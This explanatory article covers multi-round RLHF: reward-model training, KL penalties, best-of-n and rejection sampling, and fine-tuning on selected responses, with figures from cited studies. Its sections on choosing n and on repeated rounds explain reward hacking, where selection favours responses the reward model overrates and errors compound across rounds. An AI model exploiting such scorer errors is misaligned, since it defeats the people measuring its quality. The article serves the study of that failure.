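# Reward Model Retraining and Rejection Sampling in Multi-Round RLHF

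## The training loop and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any response. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce responses that score highly. The method suits tasks where most people can recognise a good answer but nobody can write down a rule for one. Large projects usually repeat this cycle several times, because comparisons between an early model's responses are a poor guide to judging a later model's responses.

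### The policy and supervised fine-tuning

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and samples one. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. In RLHF, the policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that this setting is simpler than game-playing or robotics because prompts come from a fixed dataset, a whole response counts as one action, and the reward is given once, at the end.

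After pretraining, a model only continues text. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well produce another question, such as "What is the capital of Germany?" *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) corrects this by training the model to reproduce given responses, token by token. The loss for one example is the sum, over the tokens of the response, of −log π(token | prompt and earlier tokens), so each training step makes the given response more probable. The sum normally excludes the prompt's tokens. SFT produces the first policy from responses written by people or other models. Later in the loop, SFT is applied again to responses from the policy itself.

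The SFT loss does not distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. It penalizes an invented fact and an unexpected synonym in the same way, as improbable tokens. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) lists this weakness first among its reasons for going beyond imitation.

### Comparisons and the reward model

A *comparison* consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) reports that labellers in early trials could not give consistent scores out of ten, which would have carried more information than comparisons. It also reports that comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores on synthetic tasks.

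Comparisons are noisy too. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers closely, but the labellers still agreed with researchers only 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, reports about 63% agreement with crowdworkers who were screened more lightly. A reward model therefore has to learn from labels that partly contradict each other, and the standard method is to train it to predict the probability of a label.

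The *reward model* is itself a language model, usually a copy of the SFT model, with its output layer replaced by a small linear layer that returns a single number r(x, y) for a prompt and response. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two such numbers into a probability. For responses A and B to the same prompt,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

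If responses A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that A is preferred is 50%. This probability approaches 100% as A's score rises further above B's. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, and Bai and colleagues equate one point of reward difference with about 174 Elo points.

Training chooses the reward model's weights to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For one comparison the loss is

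loss = −log P(preferred response beats the other) = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(preferred))).

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a labeller picks A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. If the labeller does pick A, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31, and a small weight update widens the gap a little. If the gap were 2, the prediction would be 88% and the loss 0.13. If the labeller picks B when the gap is 1, the loss is 1.31, and the update pushes the scores 2.7 times as strongly in the opposite direction. Over thousands of comparisons, these updates balance out where the predicted probabilities match the rate at which people choose one sort of response over another.

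Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that comparison data cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. A score of 3.2 means nothing by itself, and a 3.2 from last month's reward model may not mean the same thing as a 3.2 from this month's. Teams set the level by convention. For example, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

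The formula's predictions are also questionable when the gap is very large. With a gap of 5, it predicts that labellers will choose the better response 99.3% of the time, but a tired labeller can click the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the prediction at 95%. The usual language-model loss doesn't account for such errors.

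### KL divergence and the training objective

The reward model has learned from a limited range of responses, and its scores outside that range may be worthless. Training the policy only for the highest possible score can push it outside that range, so most RLHF penalizes the policy for moving away from a fixed reference policy π_ref, usually the SFT model.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures the distance moved. Take a response sampled from the new policy, compute the logarithm of how many times more probable it is under the new policy than under the reference, and average over many samples:

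KL(π, π_ref) = average over y from π of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A divergence of zero means that the two policies are identical. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues held the divergence at 10 nats, where a typical response is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely under the trained policy as under the original. This ratio is for whole responses, so a modest increase in the probability of each of 24 tokens is enough to produce it.

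The RLHF objective is then to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where the coefficient β sets the price of moving. In practice the penalty comes off the score of each sample. With β = 0.1, a response that scores 2.0 and is e⁵ times likelier than under the reference counts as 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. Stiennon and colleagues give the penalty two jobs. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to those in the reward model's training data.

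The penalty's effect depends on β, which teams have set very differently. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.03 for their summarisers, with rewards scaled to a variance of one. Bai and colleagues used 0.001 and suspected that they could have dropped the penalty, because their divergence typically stayed under 100 nats and the deduction therefore stayed under 0.1. A reward difference of 0.1 moves a Bradley–Terry prediction only from 50% to 52.5%. Values of β are comparable between projects only if the rewards have the same scale.

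Most early RLHF projects pursued this objective with a reinforcement learning algorithm called *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO). PPO samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and makes those that score higher than expected more probable. A second network, the value function, predicts the expected score. Within one update, moving a probability past a set limit brings no further gain, which keeps training stable.

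*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) targets the same objective without a separate reward model. The best policy under that objective is proportional to π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β), so one can invert the relation and treat β log(π/π_ref) as the reward that a given policy implies. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, making the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one.

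### One round, step by step

Before the first round, SFT produces the starting policy. A round built on rejection sampling then runs as follows.

1. The team samples two or more responses to each of a set of prompts, mostly from the current policy. Stiennon and colleagues also mixed in summaries from the initial policy, human-written references and other baselines. No model changes.
2. Labellers mark the better response in each pair. No model changes.
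3. The team trains the reward model on all comparisons so far, old and new. Only the reward model changes. From the second round onwards this step is the *reward model refresh*.
4. The policy generates n new responses to each prompt in a training set, the reward model scores them, and the team keeps the highest-scoring response to each prompt. No model changes.
5. The team fine-tunes the policy on the kept responses with the ordinary SFT loss. Only the policy changes.
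6. The team compares the new policy with the old one on prompts held back from training. If the new one is better, it supplies the responses for step 1 of the next round.

PPO can replace steps 4 and 5 or follow them, with the reward model frozen while the policy trains. DPO can update the policy directly from the comparisons in step 2. A round that uses rejection sampling or PPO this way trains the reward model and the policy at separate times, so when something breaks, the team can examine one while the other is held fixed.

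### Two meanings of "rejection sampling"

*Best-of-n* means sampling n responses to a prompt and returning the one that the reward model scores highest. In RLHF, *rejection sampling* means building a fine-tuning dataset from such selections, as in steps 4 and 5; the other n − 1 responses are the rejected samples. However, some papers use the two terms interchangeably. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which describes a question-answering model that searches the web, uses "rejection sampling" to mean best-of-n. The system chose among 4, 16 or 64 answers when answering a question, and no training followed. Anthropic's 2022 paper uses the term in the same way for some of the models its crowdworkers talked to, most often with 16 samples.

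The term "rejection sampling" first referred to a different procedure in statistics, which uses an easy-to-sample distribution to draw samples from one that is hard to sample from. The procedure draws a candidate from the easy distribution, calculates an acceptance probability from the ratio of the two distributions' densities at that candidate, and keeps the candidate with that probability. The accepted candidates follow the hard distribution exactly.

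The optimal policy of the KL-penalised objective is the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β). To sample from it, statistical rejection sampling draws a response from the reference policy and accepts it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest score any response can get. If r_max is 2.0 and β is 0.5, three samples that score 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5 have acceptance probabilities of 100%, 37% and 5%. Each sample is decided separately, so the method may keep one, two or all three, whereas best-of-3 always keeps only the first. If the scores were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, best-of-3 would still keep one response, but the statistical method would most likely reject all three and continue sampling.

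Best-of-n compares a response only with the others in its batch, and n, rather than β, sets the strength of the selection. In the RLHF literature, "rejection sampling" can mean either best-of-n or the statistical method. Ziegler and colleagues used the term for redrawing a text until it had a full stop in the right place, which is the statistical method with acceptance probabilities of one and zero.

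### Where the loop came from

Christiano and colleagues built the loop in 2017 for Atari games and simulated robots. People compared video clips one to two seconds long. The agent acted and learned while people labelled new clips and the reward model trained on the labels so far. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took people less than an hour to make. When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start instead, results were poor. One agent trained this way learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score them, so it played very long rallies.

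Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2019. During a PPO run, they retrained the reward model 19 times on new labels for the changing policy's outputs. A bug in any part stopped the whole system, and a careless labeller's work could enter training before anyone noticed. They therefore recommended a simpler, batched process of freezing the reward model and finishing policy training before collecting more comparisons.

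Stiennon and colleagues adopted batches for summarisation the next year, but say they kept revising their procedure rather than repeating a fixed cycle. They trained their main policies with PPO and used best-of-n as a simple way to test the effect of optimising different measures of quality. Best-of-n became the main method in WebGPT, whose strongest model combined SFT on human demonstrations with best-of-64 and used no reinforcement learning.

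Anthropic made repeated rounds a deliberate part of its training design in 2022, when Bai and colleagues updated the reward model and the policy roughly weekly. Meta also used repeated rounds in 2023 for Llama 2, for which Lambert counts five documented RLHF steps. Lambert describes leading models in 2026 as the product of many rounds, but not all developers still work this way. Some now train several specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then train a single model to match them on samples it generates itself. This leaves fewer successive versions of any one policy.

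## Sampling several responses and keeping the best

Once a round's reward model is trained, the policy generates a large pool of responses and the team keeps the ones the reward model scores highest. The team has to choose the prompts, the number of samples per prompt, the randomness of the sampling and the rule for keeping a response. It can store the whole pool and try several selection rules on it before training the policy on any of the responses.

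### The procedure

The prompts usually come from the SFT stage. Lambert warns in *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of the textbook's web version, that reusing every SFT prompt can cause some overfitting.

The policy then independently generates n responses to each prompt. Lambert says that successful values of n range from 10 to 30 or more, and that too few responses make training biased or noisy. For example, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) used batches of 2,048 prompts and sampled 32 responses to each prompt. It sampled from the current model in every iteration because always sampling from the starting checkpoint needed far more samples for the same progress. Some pipelines also add responses from other models to the pool.

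The reward model scores each response together with its prompt. The scores form a table with one row per prompt and one column per sample, and the selection rule determines which responses go into the training set.

### Best per prompt or best overall

Suppose that a team has four prompts, samples four responses to each, and wants four training examples.

| Prompt | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
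|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a name for a cat | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Summarise a short email | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Find the bug in a program | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Prove an inequality | −1.2 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −1.5 |

Keeping the best response to each prompt selects one from each row, with scores of 2.1, 1.7, 0.9 and −0.4. Keeping the four highest-scoring responses in the whole table selects those with scores of 2.1, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7. Three of those are cat names and the fourth is an email summary, so training includes no responses to the bug or proof prompts.

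Fine-tuning teaches the policy something only where a selected response is better than what the policy normally produces for that prompt. The best-per-prompt selections beat their own row's average by 0.46. The best-overall selections have a higher average score, 1.88 against 1.08, but they beat their own row's average by only 0.19. One of the chosen cat names is exactly average for its row.

Scores from different rows may not be comparable, because the Bradley–Terry loss only compares two responses to the same prompt. If the reward model added 4 to every score for proofs, its loss would not change, but the overall rule would select only the four proofs.

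Best-per-prompt selection, however, keeps a response even when all n are bad, and the proof that scored −0.4 may well be wrong. A minimum score would exclude that proof, but it would again drop hard prompts.

### What best-of-n does to the distribution

Best-of-n turns the policy π into a new probability distribution over responses. To derive it, take one prompt x and suppose that no two different responses have the same score. For a response y, let F(y) be the probability that a fresh sample from the policy scores no higher than y, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. The difference F(y) − F⁻(y) is π(y|x), the probability of sampling y.

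Best-of-n returns y when none of the n samples scores higher than y and at least one of them is y. The probability that no sample scores higher is F(y)ⁿ. That figure includes the cases where all n samples score strictly lower, which have probability F⁻(y)ⁿ, so

probability that best-of-n returns y = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

Any particular long response is very improbable, so F(y) and F⁻(y) are nearly equal. Their common value, u, is the response's percentile among everything the policy might produce. The difference above is then close to n × uⁿ⁻¹ × π(y|x), so best-of-n multiplies each response's probability by about n × uⁿ⁻¹, and never by more than n. With n = 16, a median response becomes about 2,000 times less likely, a response at the 83rd percentile stays about as likely as before, and the best response becomes 16 times likelier.

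The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that multiplier over the responses that best-of-n returns, or log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). The winner's percentile is the highest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, and for such a number the average of log u is −1/n. Therefore

KL(best-of-n, π) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The table below lists this divergence alongside two measures of the gain from selection. The first is the winner's expected score, in standard deviations above the mean, when scores follow a normal distribution. The second is the chance that the winner outscores a single fresh sample, which is n/(n + 1) because each of the n + 1 samples is equally likely to be the highest.

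| n | KL divergence (nats) | Expected top score | Chance of outscoring one fresh sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 98.5% |

The gain from each extra sample shrinks quickly. Going from 4 samples to 16 takes 12 more samples per prompt and raises the expected top score by about 0.74 standard deviations. Going from 16 to 64 takes 48 more and adds less than 0.6, yet the divergence grows more in this second step than in the first.

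These distances are also small compared with those reached in reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues held one of their PPO policies at 10 nats from the original model, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to get that far. The responses selected in one round therefore remain close to what the policy already produces.

### When the KL formula is only an upper bound

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that log n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers had treated as the exact divergence, is an upper bound. It becomes exact only in the limit where the same response never comes up twice. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n picks the better output with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. The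 formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and keeps rising as n grows.

The size of the error depends on how probable individual responses are. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 16 and δ at one in a million, the error is at most about 0.0005 nats, which is negligible. Long, open-ended answers meet this condition, but short factual ones often don't. For prompts like "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the formula clearly too high at around 20 samples. When the selected response's probability ε is well above 1/n, log(1/ε) is a much better estimate.

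The formula gives an upper bound on how far best-of-n has moved, so published curves that plot reward against this figure make best-of-n look slightly worse than it is.

### Llama 2's measurements, and why temperature needs retuning

The table assumes a normal distribution for convenience, but real reward scores can have any shape. In *Llama 2*, a paper on Meta's family of language models of that name, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) plotted the highest and the median reward among up to 100 samples per prompt, averaged over their training prompts. The highest reward kept rising as they added samples, while the median stayed flat. They interpreted the gap as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best response. This gain is measured by the reward model, so fine-tuning can be expected to improve the policy only to the extent that the reward model scores the top candidates correctly.

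The gap also depends on how much the samples vary, which is controlled mainly by the sampling *temperature*. The model divides its raw token scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the learned probabilities unchanged, and higher temperatures make them more even. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 1.25 changes these to about 75% and 25%. The change is small for one token, but it makes a response of several hundred tokens considerably less predictable.

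Extra randomness usually makes a single answer worse, but it can help best-of-n, because the team discards the failures and a wider spread of scores has a higher maximum. Touvron and colleagues compared temperatures on an SFT model and an RLHF model. For the RLHF model, the temperature that produced the highest reward among 10 to 100 samples was between 1.2 and 1.3. The best temperature changed as they updated the model, so they concluded that a team with limited compute has to readjust it during training.

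This is probably because RLHF concentrates the policy's probability on fewer responses, so the same temperature gives less variety than it did a round earlier. In *B-STAR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) observed such a loss directly when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition maths problems for nine rounds, always with 32 samples per problem at a temperature of 1.0. When they selected responses only by whether the final answer was correct, the share of distinct equations among the correct solutions fell sharply. Adding scores from a model that scores each solution step prevented most of that fall.

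Llama 2's best temperatures are well above the 0.7 to 1.0 that Lambert gives as common settings. A team that carries over a temperature of 0.8 from its first round may be generating 30 samples and getting the variety of far fewer. Retuning takes little compute. The team samples from the new policy at five or six temperatures on a few hundred prompts, using the n it plans to use, and compares the average top reward. It should also read some of the winners, since high temperatures produce odd text, which is the kind least covered by the reward model's training comparisons. The KL formula also needs care, because it measures the distance from the distribution that supplied the samples, and at a temperature of 1.25 that is no longer the policy's ordinary distribution.

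### Cost, length limits, duplicates and ties

With 2,048 prompts and n = 32, the policy generates 65,536 responses and the team keeps 2,048 of them. Generation usually takes longer than scoring, because the policy produces tokens one at a time while the reward model processes a finished response in a single pass. Lambert suggests sorting responses by length before scoring, so that each batch contains responses of similar length and the reward model processes less padding. Touvron and colleagues reduced the amount of generation by sampling only from their largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and training the smaller ones on its selected responses.

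A sampler also needs a maximum length, and a response that reaches this limit stops mid-sentence. A reward model trained on complete responses may score such a fragment almost arbitrarily, so dropping fragments before scoring is safer. If all n responses to a prompt reach the limit, the prompt disappears from the training set. The prompts lost this way are the ones that need long answers, so a tight limit can undo the advantage of selecting per prompt.

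Duplicate responses waste samples. If 16 samples contain only five different answers, best-of-16 chooses among five. When a team keeps several responses per prompt, duplicates also give one answer extra weight in training, so it makes sense to remove them before selection.

Ties are common when the score is pass or fail, but they also occur with ordinary reward models. Many of these run in a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, where neighbouring values between 2 and 4 are about 0.016 apart, so close scores can become equal. When several responses tie for the highest score, most software returns the first. This is harmless if the candidates are in random order, but if they have been sorted by length to speed up scoring, the software will always choose the shortest (or longest) of the tied responses, which gives the training set a length bias. Breaking ties at random avoids this.

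### Thresholds

A team can keep every response that scores above a threshold instead of keeping a fixed number. The threshold sets the balance between quantity and quality. Zeng and colleagues illustrate the extremes with 64 candidates, 16 of which are correct. Keeping only two correct ones gives a tiny dataset with no wrong responses, while keeping all 64 includes all 16 correct responses but also 48 wrong ones.

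Their method, B-STAR, resets the balance in each round. It tries combinations of temperature and threshold on a small subset of prompts, and scores each one on both the number of good responses kept and their share of the selection. It applies the best combination to the full prompt set. B-STAR beat methods with fixed settings on maths, coding and commonsense reasoning. It identifies good responses by checking their answers with a program, which is possible for all of these tasks but not for ordinary RLHF prompts.

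The absolute level of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so in multi-round training, a threshold of 1.5 for keeping responses can be strict before the reward model is retrained and lenient afterward. Setting the threshold as a percentile of the current scores avoids this problem.

With a threshold, the policy can also keep generating responses to a prompt until one passes. If a share w of its responses would pass, this takes 1/w attempts on average, and the resulting distribution diverges from the policy's by log(1/w) nats. Beirami and colleagues compared this method with best-of-n. With w = 1/16, it averages 16 attempts, the same number as best-of-16, and its result outscores a fresh sample 97% of the time, compared with 94% for best-of-16. Its divergence is also larger, at 2.77 nats compared with 1.84. Sampling to a threshold therefore gets more reward than best-of-n for the same number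 of samples, but less for the same divergence. On a hard prompt w may be close to zero, so the number of attempts needs a cap.

### Choosing n when the reward model makes mistakes

All the gains described so far are measured by the reward model's own score. The response with the highest score tends to be one that the reward model has overrated. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually someone who has overestimated the item's value.

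The highest-scoring of n sampled responses is in the reward model's top 5% of the policy's responses with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 19% for n = 4, 56% for n = 16 and 96% for n = 64. At 64 samples, the true quality of the selected response depends almost entirely on whether the reward model can rank responses within that top 5%, and past some n, true quality can fall.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derived a bound that shows what the best n depends on. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the gap in true reward between best-of-n and an ideal policy is at most about

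C/n + ε√n.

Here ε is the reward model's typical error on the policy's responses, and C measures how rarely the policy produces what the ideal policy would. If one response in a hundred is good and the ideal policy returns only those, C is 100. Drawing more samples shrinks C/n, because the pool is more likely to contain a good response, but enlarges ε√n, because the pool is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one. The two terms balance when n is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3). Halving the reward model's error therefore justifies about 1.6 times as many samples, and prompts where good answers are eight times rarer justify four times as many. The bound describes the worst case and its constants are unknown, so it indicates whether to raise or lower n but not what value to use.

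In their experiments, improving the reward model helped far more than refining the selection rule. They ran best-of-8,192 with the small model Phi-3-Mini as the policy and compared four reward models. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, the weakest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% and the strongest raised it by 13.1%. They also tested a more cautious rule, which chooses at random among the responses above a cutoff and gives higher scores more weight. With the weakest reward model, this rule turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain, but with the two best reward models it did no better than plain best-of-n on the same problems.

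A team can also estimate the best n for its own policy. Khalaf and colleagues proved, under fairly general assumptions, that the average true reward changes direction at most once as n grows, so it has at most one peak. Their method needs a calibration set of responses with two scores each, one from the reward model and one from a trusted standard such as a larger and slower judge. The team ranks the responses by reward model score and records the trusted score at each percentile u, from 0 to 1. Averaging those trusted scores with weights n × uⁿ⁻¹ predicts the true reward for any n, so the team doesn't have to run best-of-n at each setting. The policy and the reward model both change between rounds, so the team has to recalibrate each round.

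For problems with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked out when extra samples start to do harm. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct response beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that both groups have normally distributed scores, that correct responses score higher on average by an amount d, and that wrong responses have the larger standard deviation, by an amount s. Wrong responses then start to win at around

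n = exp(d²/(2s²)).

If d is 1, that happens at about 23 samples when s is 0.4 and at about 270,000 when s is 0.2. A modest difference in spread thus determines whether the limit matters, so a value of n that was safe for one reward model may not be safe for the next.

Yano and colleagues checked this pattern with several leading open reward models on 2,878 problem-model pairs, with 10,000 responses for each pair. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong responses often varied more. The researchers then built a stopping rule that needs no correctness labels. After at least 32 samples, the rule splits the scores into a high group and a low group, treats the high group as correct and the low group as wrong, and stops sampling once it estimates that n has passed the crossover. With a reward model that was especially prone to this failure, the rule beat plain best-of-n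 on the affected problems and used fewer samples. It did not improve results where accuracy was still rising with n.

Another option is *soft best-of-n*, which picks a response at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). A large λ gives ordinary best-of-n, and λ = 0 ignores the scores. In their simulations, Khalaf and colleagues found that a well-chosen λ avoided the loss at large n. But *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried four settings on robot-control models with 75 candidates per decision, and found none that was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations across the kinds of scoring error it tested.

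Before tuning n, a team should check whether selecting responses with its reward model helps. Lambert recommends fine-tuning one copy of the policy on the responses the reward model selects and another on responses picked at random from the same pool. If the first copy is no better than the second, either the reward model does not score good responses above bad ones on those prompts, or the pool contains too few good responses.

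## Fine-tuning on the selected responses

Best-of-n generates n responses to every question. Fine-tuning the policy on the selected responses moves the extra sampling to training, and the new policy then needs one sample per question. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe fine-tuning in general as this kind of trade between training and inference computation.

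The training step is ordinary SFT, with the winner for each prompt as the response to reproduce. Its target is the best-of-n distribution itself. Write B(y|x) for the probability that best-of-n returns y. With unlimited winners for a prompt, the SFT loss would be

loss = −(average over y from B of log π(y|x)),

and the KL divergence between best-of-n and the policy is

KL(B, π) = average over y from B of log B(y|x) − average over y from B of log π(y|x).

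The first term on the right does not depend on the policy being trained, so any step that lowers the loss lowers the divergence by the same amount. Both are smallest when π equals B.

The updates do not use rejected responses. Rejected responses become less probable only because the selected ones become more probable and all probabilities sum to one.

### How close the policy gets

A real round yields one selected response per prompt, so the policy has to learn what selected responses have in common by training across prompts. SFT reinforces a response's incidental features, such as its opening phrase, as strongly as the features that led to its high score, and the effects of the incidental features cancel out only over many prompts.

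The direction of the divergence also matters. KL(B, π) averages over the responses that best-of-n selects, so it is barely affected by the poor responses that a policy still produces. Suppose the policy gives 5% of its probability to a group of poor responses, and best-of-n returns that group 2,000 times less often. This adds about 0.05 nats to KL(B, π) but 0.33 nats to KL(π, B).

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) give figures for the shortfall in *RAFT*. RAFT, short for reward-ranked fine-tuning, is the simplest version of the method. Each iteration fine-tunes the current policy for two passes on the highest-reward responses to 2,048 prompts, and the reward model never changes. Their starting policy, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on Anthropic's dialogue data, had an average reward of 0.77, and best-of-32 sampling from it averaged 3.43. Training with 32 samples per prompt typically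 levelled off after 10 to 12 iterations. The resulting policy averaged 2.29, so training recovered 57% of the gain from best-of-32 sampling on the starting policy.

Sampling more responses per prompt raised the final reward slightly. At a temperature of 0.85, going from 8 samples per prompt to 32 raised it from 2.18 to 2.33. In similar runs at a temperature of 1.0, the same change increased training time from 5 hours to 7. The increase was this small partly because runs with more samples needed fewer iterations.

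### Repeated rounds with the same reward model

If fine-tuning copied best-of-n perfectly, k rounds would give the same distribution as taking the best of n^k samples from the first policy. Let u be a response's percentile under the first policy, as ranked by the reward model. A fresh sample from that policy lands at or below u with probability u. The best of n samples does so only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. In the second round, every sample already follows that distribution, so the best of n lands at or below u with probability (uⁿ)ⁿ, or u^(n²). After k rounds, the probability is u^(n^k).

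With n = 16, three rounds equal best-of-4,096. The resulting policy is 7.3 nats from the first one by the KL formula, compared with 1.8 after one round. The three rounds achieve this selection strength with only 48 samples per prompt instead of 4,096.

All of that selection relies on scores from the same reward model. Half of the responses that best-of-4,096 returns are in the top 0.017% of the first policy's responses. If the reward model learned from 10,000 comparisons between samples from that policy, only three or four of them would include a response ranked that high, so the model mostly extrapolates when it orders responses in that range. In the worst-case bound from Huang and colleagues, the harm from reward-model errors grows with √n, so it is 16 times larger at n = 4,096 than at n = 16. Repeating rounds with an unchanged reward model therefore optimises more strongly for the same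 errors, and a mistake that raised a response's score in the first round raises it again in the second and third.

Fine-tuning copies imperfectly in practice, so n^k is an upper limit. At that limit, ten RAFT iterations with 32 samples would equal best-of-10¹⁵, but the trained policy scored lower than a single best-of-32 selection. Reward does keep rising over repeated rounds, though. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a summarisation model to match best-of-2 or best-of-4 of its own recent version, and compared it with models trained towards best-of-4, 8 or 16 of the original. The models with a fixed target stopped improving, those with the smallest n first, while the models with a moving target continued to gain reward. At the same KL divergence, the two kinds scored about the same.

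All these gains are in proxy reward. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) also reports human ratings. The researchers trained translation models against a fixed reward model and used it to score the results from 0 to 100. On a German–English dataset, the supervised model scored 70.9. Training on one batch of its own samples raised the score to 77.8, and training on a second batch, sampled from the improved policy, raised it to 83.1. Human raters preferred every fine-tuned variant to the supervised model, but they ranked the variants differently from the reward model and rated training on one batch highest. The researchers attribute this to the reward model becoming less accurate as the policy moved away from the one that had produced the original data. They suggested retraining the reward model on human labels for the newest policy's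 outputs before each new batch, but did not test this.

### Methods that use more of the samples

With n = 16, RAFT generates and scores sixteen responses per prompt but trains only on the highest-scoring one. The other fifteen contain information about what to avoid and how much better the best response is, and several methods use part of this information.

ReST, which Gulcehre and colleagues introduced, keeps every response above a reward threshold and uses each batch several times. A "Grow" step samples a large batch from the current policy. A series of "Improve" steps then fine-tunes the policy on smaller, higher-scoring subsets of that batch, as the threshold rises through values such as 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. The learning rate falls over these steps because small subsets are easy to overfit. The original human translations stay in the mixture if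 they pass the threshold, which helps keep the policy's output close to ordinary text. Generation takes the most compute, so using one batch for four or five Improve steps saves a lot of it.

*Beyond Human Data* (2023) interprets a simplified ReST as expectation–maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. The first step is sampling and filtering, and the second is fine-tuning. In the exact version, repeating these steps never lowers a bound on how likely the policy is to produce a rewarded response. This guarantee applies to the reward as given, so it does not protect against errors in the reward model.

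*RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the poor responses as well. It sampled 16 responses per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which gives 120 possible pairs, and trained the policy with DPO on the pairs whose score gap passed a threshold. The threshold applies to a logistic function of the gap, so it keeps the pairs in which the reward model is confident. A 90% cutoff, for instance, requires a gap of 2.2 on the Bradley–Terry scale. One winning response can appear in 15 pairs, so the 120 pairs carry much less information than 120 separate comparisons.

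RS-DPO did better than SFT on the winners alone on two benchmarks judged by GPT-4. Khaki and colleagues attribute SFT's weaker results to overfitting and to leaving the other responses unused. Training on pairs of the best and worst responses came second to RS-DPO, but pairing the best response with a random one could leave the policy worse than before training, probably because the random response treated as the loser was sometimes a good answer.

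Statistical rejection sampling optimisation (RSO) changes which responses form the pairs. DPO's derivation works best with pairs sampled from the optimal policy of the KL-penalised objective, and statistical rejection sampling can approximate such samples. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, drew 64 responses per prompt from the SFT policy and used this method to keep eight. They paired these, labelled the pairs with the reward model, and trained on them with a DPO-style loss. As the KL coefficient β approaches zero, the procedure keeps only the eight highest-scoring responses. A larger β lets through more lower-scoring responses, which suits a less trustworthy reward model. Of the values they tried (0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5), 0.5 worked best.

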